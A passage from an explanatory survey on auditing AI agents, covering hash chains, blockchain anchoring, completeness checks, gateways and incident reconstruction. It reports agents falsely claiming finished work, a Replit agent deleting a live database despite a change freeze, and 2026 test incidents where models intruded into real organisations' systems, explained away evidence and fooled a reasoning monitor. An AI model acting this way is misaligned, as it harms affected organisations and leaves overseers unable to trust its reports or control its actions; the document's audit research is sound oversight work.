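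A witness is an independent party that signs a log's latest root only after checking that it extends the roots the witness signed before. If a client requires signatures from most of a fixed group of witnesses, an operator can't easily get two conflicting histories approved. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built devices, called ArmoredWitness, that trusted custodians look after. All of them depend on the reputation of one operator, TrustFabric, and transparency.dev wants more independent networks. Witnesses don't read the entries, so they would sign the root of a log even if its entries were false.

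### The Flight Recorder tests

Lodging a hash with an outside party or on a public ledger is called anchoring. In the Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches and build a Merkle tree for each. They then combine the tree's root, Mₜ, with the previous batch's result:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁)

The recorder publishes Rₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it. The recorder puts no event content on the ledger. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch no longer matches the one that now precedes it.

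In September 2026 the researchers reported tests of five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one. A program generated events to imitate an agent using eight kinds of tools. The timings, in microseconds (µs, millionths of a second), come from 30 runs at 10,000 events.

| Configuration | Layer added | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Reordering caught | Forks caught |
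|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schema | Structured fields, compact format | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain | Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle | Tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Full | Anchoring on a blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log. The paper describes the totals as the amount added, but either time is negligible beside a model's response time. Every hundredth event takes longer because it closes a batch. The 99th-percentile time rose to about 4 milliseconds with the Merkle tree and 30 milliseconds with anchoring, which involves signing a blockchain transaction. The anchoring time excludes sending the transaction,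 which a live system could do in the background.

The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real sessions of SWE-agent, a coding agent. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a median of 2.4 microseconds. The sample is small, but it suggests that the delay is short for real events as well as artificial ones.

To test tamper detection, the researchers edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log, including the last two. The chain did not detect edits or deletions at the final position because no later entry held that event's hash. In the filter log, someone could change entry 4 from "accepts" to "rejects" without breaking a link. The Merkle configuration detected these changes because it had already fixed the event's hash when it closed the batch.

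The fourth attack was a fork, in which two histories share a beginning and then diverge, so that a dishonest operator could show different versions to different people. Each branch was valid on its own, so checking only one could not reveal the fork. The researchers anchored the original branch, created a second with a separate recorder, and compared the second branch's roots with the published ones. The roots differed at all ten positions tested. No configuration produced a false alarm.

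The chain caught edits in the middle of the log only because the simulated attacker left the later hashes unchanged. An administrator who recalculates them, as in the forged filter log, in effect creates a fork, and the chain detected no forks. The Merkle tree has the same weakness if the attacker can rebuild it and nobody else holds the old root. Each tampering test was also run only once, on artificial events, and the results mostly confirm the mathematical predictions.

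Bindschaedler and colleagues found that running the layers adds little overhead. They did not test other forms of anchoring, such as timestamped logs or signed digests like AWS's, so their experiments do not show that a blockchain works better than these alternatives.

### The cost of a shorter window

An intruder who takes over the recorder can rewrite any events that have not yet been anchored, unless a copy exists elsewhere. Anchoring more often leaves fewer events exposed but costs more. The researchers measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network and projected the price of anchoring 100,000 events, assuming one event per second. They compared Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a layer-2 network, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum in batches.

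| Events per anchor | Unprotected window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 500 seconds | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar figures are illustrative because they assume particular fees and an Ethereum price of $2,500. The windows depend on how quickly the agent generates events. If the purchasing agent at Ana's firm generates 1,000 events a day, a batch of 100 takes nearly two and a half hours to fill on average. The firm would do better to anchor at fixed time intervals. At the paper's prices, one anchor a minute would cost about $3.30 a day on layer 2 and nearly $10,000 a day on Ethereum itself.

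### Choosing an anchor

Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a sensible rule. Hash chains on write-once storage are enough for internal audit. If the parties can agree in advance on a timestamping authority or a transparency log, using one may well be cheaper and simpler than using a blockchain. A public ledger becomes worthwhile when they have no agreed intermediary.

By that rule, most firms don't need a blockchain. Ana's firm already has an account with the supplier, and their contract could name a timestamping authority. The two companies could also exchange hashes directly. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a similar scheme in which machines record the current hash of one another's logs, so that rewriting one log means rewriting the others too. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes blockchain anchoring but accepts that timestamping services and transparency logs may provide similar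 properties under different trust assumptions. It warns that a log the operator runs for itself still requires everyone else to trust the operator.

The case for a ledger is strongest when an agent buys from a company it has not dealt with before. No contract names a timestamping authority, and either side might distrust one that the other picked afterwards. A ledger entry also survives if the firm that made it closes. A ledger can expose a firm that anchors two histories under the same identity, whereas a timestamping authority would stamp both without detecting the conflict. Ledgers and transparency logs can also work together. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* uses Ethereum as a witness for a public log of software signatures.

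The firm and the supplier must still agree on which ledger address belongs to the firm, or the firm could keep a second history under another address. The supplier also needs the entry itself and the Merkle proof, which the ledger doesn't store. If the firm loses its only copy of the log, the anchor still proves that a log existed, but the quantity ordered can't be recovered from it. For a firm with regular suppliers, timestamps and an off-site copy are the better investment.

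Whichever anchor a firm uses, someone outside the team that runs the agent should check that the hashes arrive on schedule. An operator who wants time to rewrite events can delay sending a hash and blame a network fault. If the checker expects a hash every minute, they will notice the delay, but they won't be able to detect an order that the gateway never logged.

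## Checking that the records are complete and support a claim

If the purchasing agent at Ana's firm places an order and no program logs it, every hash and signature in the log will still be correct, because they protect only the entries that were written.

Records can lose entries even when no one tampers with them. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that refunds $450 after a gateway approves the refund. The database of approvals then crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. When it restarts, its hash chain is shorter but still valid. Shaw reproduced the fault by letting a database confirm entries before saving them to disk. Over five crashes, the database lost seven decisions that the requesting program had already received, yet every chain still passed its check.

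Ordinary agent software also leaves things out. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent SWE-agent unmodified. When the model proposed several tool calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason affected 19 of 28 runs in one set. The researchers also added a hash chain to another coding agent, aider, and made it falsify its records as it wrote them. It omitted a model reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14, and all 28 records still passed the hash chain's verification.

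Reading records carefully is not a reliable way to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and showed each altered record to three people. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. One AI model caught 85% of the alterations, but it also flagged 42% of the untouched records.

### Comparing the log with an independent record

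Zhao borrows a distinction from financial auditing between occurrence, which means that a recorded event happened, and completeness, which means that every event was recorded. To test occurrence, an auditor takes each entry in the agent's log and looks for it in a record that the agent doesn't write. To test completeness, the auditor takes each entry in that record and looks for it in the agent's log.

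Suppose the agent's log for November lists 212 orders and the suppliers' own logs list 214 under the agent's credential. The figures are invented:

| Result of the comparison | Orders | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| In both logs, with the same details | 208 | The logs agree |
| In both logs, with different details | 1 | The program changed the quantity, or one log is wrong |
| Only in the agent's log | 3 | The order never arrived, the supplier lost its entry, or the agent's entry is false |
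| Only in a supplier's log | 5 | The agent's log lost the entry, the agent bypassed its log, or someone else used the credential |

The totals differ by only two, but nine orders need investigation. Checking in one direction would miss some of them. An auditor who only looked up the agent's 212 entries would not find the five orders the agent didn't log.

The comparison works best if both logs contain the same order number. Without a shared number, the auditor has to match orders by supplier, item and quantity, and could mistake two separate orders of 40 filters for one. The independent record must also cover the event the auditor is checking. An authorization server's log can show that a grant existed, a gateway's log can show that the order left the firm, and the supplier's log can show that it arrived.

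The firm also needs to be able to get the supplier's log. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the API operator sign a receipt for each call it receives and publish it in encrypted form where the agent's owner can find it. The agent couldn't forge these receipts. But the API operator can collude with the agent's operator, and API operators have so far had no reason to issue receipts. A valid receipt also proves only that one call took place, not that the owner has all the receipts.

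Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison on coding agents. They kept an outside ledger of the messages between each agent program and its model, the processes the program started and the files it changed. In a test of 84 runs with comparison rules fixed beforehand, the method found 64 of 66 planted alterations. The check for invented material flagged none of the 84 untouched records, and the check for omissions flagged 15, all because of SWE-agent's dropped calls.

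The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so longer jobs may be harder to compare. The ledger also lacked some details. For example, if an agent never sent its last tool output back to the model, the ledger contained only the process's exit code. Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. To check for that, the researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in those runs and found an exact match. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself.

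### Estimating what every log missed

Sometimes no log is complete. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) adapts a method for counting hidden populations from overlapping lists.

Suppose the agent's activity log contains 90 orders and a later look at the suppliers' systems finds 80, of which 72 are in both. The suppliers' systems therefore show 72 of the 90 logged orders, or 80%. If they show the same share of unlogged orders, the 80 they contain are 80% of the total, which must be 100. The two lists together contain 98 different orders, so the estimate is that both missed two:

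missing orders = (only in the log × only in the suppliers' systems) ÷ in both = (18 × 8) ÷ 72 = 2

Theodoro tested the approach on replayed agent sessions while interrupting the logging. In 269 of 277 usable runs, the method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions. Another 23 planned runs had technical faults, and counting them all as failures would leave the result too uncertain to show that the method met its 90% target. When the method used the two activity logs without a record of the final state, its interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had removed entries from both logs.

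The method can also fail without warning. In simulations where the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final state didn't show, the intervals looked almost as precise as before but contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. At best, an auditor can learn from the estimate how many orders are missing, but can't use it to identify them.

### Turning a statement into a claim an auditor can test

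A firm may say that its agent is safe, or that a person approves everything important, without saying which records would prove it wrong. Zhao's method is adapted from professional assurance work. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the parties must settle the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

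An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if evidence shows that the records captured every such action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record. If the violation is that something is absent, such as an approval, the auditor can establish it only if the log that should contain it is complete for the relevant period.

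Zhao's teaching case concerns a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". A worksheet turns this into a narrower claim:

| Element | What the parties settle in advance |
|---|---|
| Policy | P-7, version 3: every external email with an attachment needs a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email |
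| Scope | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent), grant log (the authorization server), delivery log (the mail gateway) |
| Decision rule | One proven violation contradicts the claim; support requires evidence covering every email |

The new version leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once, so even a verdict of "supported" would not prove the firm's original sentence.

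### The email case in five states of evidence

In State A, only the agent's configuration is available. Its settings let the agent email any address and include an approval step. The claim can't be confirmed or refuted from these settings because they show what the agent could do, not what it sent in March.

In **state B**, three records match. The agent logged that email tx-19 used grant g-5531. The authorization server recorded a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment. Four seconds later, the mail gateway logged the delivery with a matching hash. This email complied, but the auditor still has to check all the others.

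In **State C**, an action has a confirmation but no grant. The agent's log for email tx-23 contains a confirmation from the agent's chat window but lists no grant. The gateway delivered the email to an outside address. The authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant covering the email. This contradicts the March claim, regardless of the evidence for the other emails.

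The agent's own interface recorded a click to confirm, but P-7 requires a grant for that recipient and attachment. Despite the verdict, the user may have wanted to send the email. If the policy had accepted confirmations in the chat window, the claim would have been undecidable, because only the agent's side had recorded the approval.

**State D: a missing identifier.** The log entry for email tx-31 names no grant and lacks the correlation identifier, which links records of the same action across systems. The firm also lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving data to new storage. A person may have approved the email, but no surviving record shows it. The identifier could have helped the auditor find another trace of the approval, but would not have proved approval by itself. Zhao therefore treats the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping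 failure.

**State E: a valid log with an email missing.** The agent's log passes its signature and hash checks and lists three emails, but the gateway's log shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but P-7 applies only to emails the agent sent, so this case is undecidable too. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor might have settled it.

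### Why support needs more than a signed log

Zhao sets three conditions for supporting a claim and proves, within a simplified model, that each is necessary. The proofs share a step that compares two versions of March that leave exactly the same records, although the claim is true in one and false in the other. An auditor who sees only those records must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in one version and "contradicted" in the other, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

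The first condition is coverage, which requires evidence that no violating action went unrecorded. For example, the agent's log alone can't support the claim that every email the agent sent in March complied, even if the claim is true. If the agent had also sent an unapproved email without logging it, the claim would be false but the log would be the same.

The second is authorisation, meaning independent evidence that a person approved the specific action the policy covers. If only the agent recorded the approvals for its emails, the log can't prove that a person approved every email, even if someone did, because the agent could have recorded an approval that nobody gave. A record from the authorisation server is also insufficient if it omits the recipient, because the person might have approved a different address.

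An auditor has to check a log's completeness separately from its integrity. Suppose an agent signs its log and lodges the log's hash with an outside party, but never logs an email it sent. The log still passes both checks, because the signature and the hash cover only the entries that were recorded.

Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than supporting one. For example, the claim that an agent had approval for every email it sent is false if the agent definitely sent one email for which a complete grant log contains no matching approval.

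These proofs depend on assumptions that may not hold. Zhao assumes that the agent's side may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and that independent writers are accurate, so an auditor should confirm with the gateway that an email went out before calling it a violation. Zhao also counts a gateway as independent if another team at the same firm runs it. That may satisfy the firm's internal auditors, but a customer in a dispute with the firm has less reason to accept it.

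Zhao invented the email case without running an agent, and no one has reported a field test of the method. Zhao suggests testing it by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some of the evidence, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Routing every call through one gateway

A gateway between the agent and outside systems can provide the independent record these checks need. Surapani and colleagues connect this design to complete mediation, an old security principle that a system should check every attempted access when it happens. In Ana's firm, the gateway could block any order over the €2,500 cap and number each call so that a lost entry leaves a gap in the sequence.

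Shaw's gateway saves each decision before it replies to the agent, and returns an error if the save fails. Shaw ran it 70 times with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached the requesting program was in the log. On the single laptop used for testing, the gateway handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer, which is more than enough for a purchasing agent.

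When the gateway doesn't respond, the software on the agent's side can either block the call or let it run and record that it ran without a decision. The product that Shaw tested lets it run by default. A firm that wants to prevent all unapproved purchases would have to change that setting, and then its agent couldn't order anything while the gateway was down.

An approval in the gateway's log also doesn't prove that the order went out. In Shaw's tests, the gateway recorded 287 decisions for requests that got no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the requesting program's two-second deadline. The firm needs the supplier's log to know which approved orders arrived.

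The biggest weakness of numbering entries at a gateway is that calls can bypass it. These calls never get a number, so they leave no gap. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) proves that checking the numbering for gaps finds every omission, but only if no tool runs outside the gateway and the gateway saves each entry before the action. Theodoro simulated a case where 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, and intervals for the total number of actions, based on the gateway's numbering, contained the true total in only 0.2% of trials.

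The gateway also has to record individual actions. Theodoro gave an agent a tool that could run many operations from one script, and the agent used it for 86% of its 1,283 actions. The gateway logged one entry per script. If the purchasing agent worked that way, a single entry could cover a dozen orders.

A firm can close most other routes by keeping the supplier's credentials only in the gateway and blocking the agent's other network connections. Dai and colleagues confined agents to a network whose only exit was their recording program, and no outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. These controls wouldn't cover tools that a model provider runs in its own data centres, or orders that an employee places through the supplier's website.

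*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, before an agent starts work, the deployer publish a signed list of the routes it records and those it knows it doesn't record. After an incident, investigators could then tell whether a missing record had disappeared or the deployer had never planned to keep it.

### What hardware attestation adds

The supplier still has to trust the firm's gateway, because the firm could install a version that leaves out inconvenient orders. Hardware attestation offers some protection. A security chip measures the software as it loads and signs the result, and an outside verifier compares that measurement with the expected one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes tying these measurements to an agent's action records, so that a reviewer can check which software was running when the system wrote each record.

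Sokolov tried this with a simulated security chip. The verifier detected a measurement changed to represent a different model, and an old measurement presented as new. It also rejected a false outcome attached to a valid measurement. The experiment shows that the procedure can work, but it doesn't test the security of real hardware.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is correct or that anyone authorised an action. A genuine gateway that didn't check the cap would still have forwarded the €20,000 order. The supplier would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the outside verifier.

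Attestation also doesn't ensure that every call reaches the gateway. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that protected hardware protects the logs it maintains, but the surrounding system must get all the relevant events into them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes an attested program that forwards requests to language models. The design controls where the program sends readable data, but it doesn't confine network traffic, because the computer running the program still carries all of it. Even if its gateway had perfect attestation, the firm would need to block routes that bypass it.

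### When an agent reports that it has finished

An agent usually ends a job by telling the user what it did, and that report can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and other tools for two weeks. Someone asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the online mailbox. The study was designed to find failures, not to measure how often they occur.

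Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overstate their work, using 12 models and five tasks that required reviewing a set of files. The agents failed to open every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though one distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete reviews. About two-thirds of the misleading reports falsely claimed a full review, and the rest didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

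The same problem occurs in real work, but at a lower rate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one session, an agent said it had fixed missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had changed the code, but the new code discarded every command that would have created a table.

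Neither study measured purchasing, so their rates may not apply to Ana's agent. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) is closer to her case, because it includes tasks such as returning an item to an online shop. The researchers altered websites to make the tasks harder. Four of the six agents that worked from page text declared nearly every run complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one failed run, the agent submitted a return, received a false success message and stopped without checking the order's status.

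If the purchasing agent tells Ana that it has ordered 40 filters, someone should look up the order in the supplier's system before relying on the agent's report. The agent could make the check itself, but someone would then have to check its report of the result too. A separate program that reads the order directly from the supplier's system and compares the quantity with Ana's request would have caught the order for 400, perhaps before it shipped.

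## Reconstructing what happened after an incident

If no program compares the order with Ana's request, her firm may discover the mistake only when 400 filters arrive. Someone then has to work out what happened from records that people and software may still be changing.

### The investigator's procedure

The investigator should first preserve the evidence, because the agent program may overwrite old sessions and the supplier may correct its catalogue page the same afternoon. This means copying the gateway's log, the agent program's files and standing instructions, the authorization server's record of grants and the catalogue page, and asking the supplier and the model provider to keep their records. The firm should revoke the agent's token at once so that the agent can't place more orders, but keep the token's identifier. If the identifier appears in two companies' logs, the investigator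 can use it to match entries about the same event.

The investigator then has to put the entries in sequence. If the supplier's clock runs two seconds slow, its log may show the order arriving before the gateway sent it. The investigator can correct some of these errors because a reply must follow its request, and an entry in a hash chain must follow the one whose hash it contains. The Flight Recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues also numbers every event and can tag calls that ran at the same time, so that the investigator doesn't mistake the order in which results came back for cause and effect.

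After establishing the sequence of events, the investigator compares the model's proposal, the request the gateway sent, and the order the supplier booked. The supplier's record is the best evidence of what took effect.

To trace authority, an investigator works backwards from the call to the token, then to the grant, and finally to a person. If the purchasing agent passed the job to an ordering agent, the investigator needs both agents' logs. For each delegated action, The Flight Recorder stores the hash of the event in the requesting agent's log that led to it. It also keeps the wording of any approval prompt, which would show whether Ana had approved 40 filters or just "an order".

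The investigator also collects everything that went into the model before the call, including Ana's instruction, the catalogue page, tool results and earlier messages.

The investigator should wait until then to choose between explanations, and each one should predict something that hasn't yet been checked. If the program confuses packs with single filters, other orders for packs will also be ten times too large. If a hidden line on the catalogue page caused the error, the saved page will contain it, and other customers' agents may have over-ordered too. A slip by the model predicts neither, and it fits almost any record in which nobody has looked for the alternatives, so it is easy to settle on too early.

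### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted data from his live database, which covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) based its account on Lemkin's social media posts, in which he said he had ordered a freeze on all changes.

Lemkin discovered the deletion himself and questioned the agent. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked when queries returned empty results. It also told him that restoring the earlier data wouldn't work, but he then recovered it by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reported. That lack of access could explain the agent's wrong answer about recovery without any intent to mislead.

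The agent's replies read like a full confession to disobeying an order, but an investigator who relied on them alone could miss what SaaStr considered the main cause. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to production data during development sessions. SaaStr accepted some of the fault because it had not realised that its preview and development databases were the same. The two explanations can both be true, since the agent ignored the freeze and the forbidden change led to the loss of live data because the database was shared.

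Lemkin's posts and chat screenshots aren't enough to distinguish the two causes properly. That would require the exact command, the credential used to run it and the database's own log of what it executed. The Flight Recorder's environment field might not have helped much, because the agent could have accurately labelled its work "development" and still changed live data.

Neither side denied that the agent had made the deletion. Masad wrote on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised to separate development databases from live ones. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

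### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Lemkin noticed the damage while he was still working with the agent. In the 2026 cases, laboratories' own models entered other companies' systems during security tests, and the laboratories found out much later.

| Intrusion | When it took place | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July |
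| Three Claude models at three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August |

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, which the company used to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials involved. It analyzed the log with language models and finished in hours instead of days. Safety filters on commercial models blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

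Those records showed what the intruder had done, but not whose agents were involved or which model ran them. OpenAI had that information but did not know it mattered. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, the match suggested that the two companies were investigating the same event. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server's name and the same outside storage account in its own records.

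OpenAI had received earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant that was. The delay came more from failing to connect the records than from missing records. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

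Attributing actions to individual agents was harder. OpenAI had given many test runs the same credential for the software store, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had acted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the messaging and 700 in the attack.

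The investigators had unusually broad access, but OpenAI could redact the report, and the company's handling of the incident was out of scope. The data lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and there was so much data that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained some false entries, all on a small scale as far as the investigators could tell. Even a complete transcript therefore needs checking against a record that the agent couldn't alter, such as Hugging Face's log.

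OpenAI accepted that its models had carried out the intrusion. It described their actions as unintended and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### Anthropic's retrospective search

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

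Anthropic had held transcripts of these intrusions for up to three months. It acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The search was also incomplete because the AI agents running it missed a set of transcripts. Staff found those transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, and discovered the January incident in them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other case as serious.

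The instructions help explain what the models did. In each test, Claude was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were in scope, so an investigator tracing the authorization for Claude's actions would find an order to attack a target but no stated limit on which systems it could attack.

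In July Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. A partner company, Irregular, had built the test environment, but Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In September Anthropic revised its diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

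A separate case also suggests that the configuration error does not explain everything. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Why a rerun is not a replay

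Anthropic's September assessment shows the uses and limits of rerunning a model to investigate an incident. In one incident, an internal research model recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and stopped. The July account described this as a tentative sign that newer models respond better. When researchers later restarted the model from the same point many times, letting it take up to ten further actions each time, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs.

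The transcript proves that the model stopped in the original run, but the reruns show that this was probably luck. An investigator who had only the reruns would most likely have concluded, wrongly, that the model had carried on.

A rerun also needs outside systems to respond to the agent. Anthropic couldn't send the same commands to the affected companies again, so for longer reruns a Claude model made up the systems' replies. Ana's firm would have a smaller version of this problem, because the supplier's prices, stock and catalogue page may have changed since 1 December.

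Reruns are more useful for testing a suspected cause. The researchers changed one detail of a transcript at a time and measured how often the model's behaviour changed. When Claude Mythos 5 was about to commit to its attack, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that possibility in its reasoning from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Stating unambiguously that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

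That result weakens the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fake. In a further test, the researchers reminded the model that only systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its turns came in between.

These percentages are approximate. AI graders classified the results, and the reruns kept the earlier part of the transcript, so harmful steps already in it may have encouraged more. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between versions than in any single rate.

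### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

An investigator can also ask the model why it acted. The model generates its answer from the transcript, as it would for any other question, so a fluent explanation may have little to do with what caused the action.

Anthropic's researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. Almost none did by the time it carried out the plan, although the risk remained. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When they asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases.

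Leading questions distort the answers in the other direction. The researchers told the internal research model that it had explained away evidence that its surroundings were real, and asked whether that was biased. The model conceded at least part of the charge every time. Other tests supported the charge, but the confessions added little because the question had already stated what the model then admitted. Lemkin also got his agent's confession by questioning it.

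Later questions can't shape the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning can still mislead the reader. In July Anthropic concluded that Claude thought it was in a simulation, because its reasoning repeatedly described one. The company now regrets making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A new type of automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

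Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a fair reason for investigators to read them for leads they can check against other evidence. An agent's report that it panicked can't be checked, so investigators shouldn't use it to decide who was at fault.

### Recovering responsibility when the logs are missing

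All of these investigations had logs or transcripts to search. Sometimes only the agents' finished text survives, for example when someone copies a report by several agents into an email and loses the record of which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues describe experiments on recovering that information with a method called implicit execution tracing.

A language model usually has several acceptable choices for its next word. The method shifts those choices slightly, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. The pattern is statistically detectable only in a long enough passage. An auditor with the matching registry moves a window along the text, scores each stretch against the agents' patterns, and looks for points where the best match changes. This produces an ordered list of passages, each with a probable author.

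The researchers tested teams of four to six agents. Some teams passed work along a chain, some reported to a central agent, and others formed a tree.

| What the auditor tries to recover | Result across the team structures |
|---|---|
| Which agent wrote each token (a word or part of a word) | 81.8% to 86.7% correct |
| Where each agent's passage begins and ends | Overlap of 0.814 to 0.843, where 1 is perfect |
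| The order in which agents' passages follow one another | Similarity of 0.912 to 0.949, where 1 is perfect |

They also damaged the evidence by removing agents' names, reshuffling the boundaries between turns or replacing sensitive passages with placeholders. With every name removed, the method attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the material to the right agent, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the other methods. That is a clear improvement but a poor basis for blaming anyone, because guessing evenly among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. However, the other methods' lower scores suggest that the test was harder than picking one agent from four to six.

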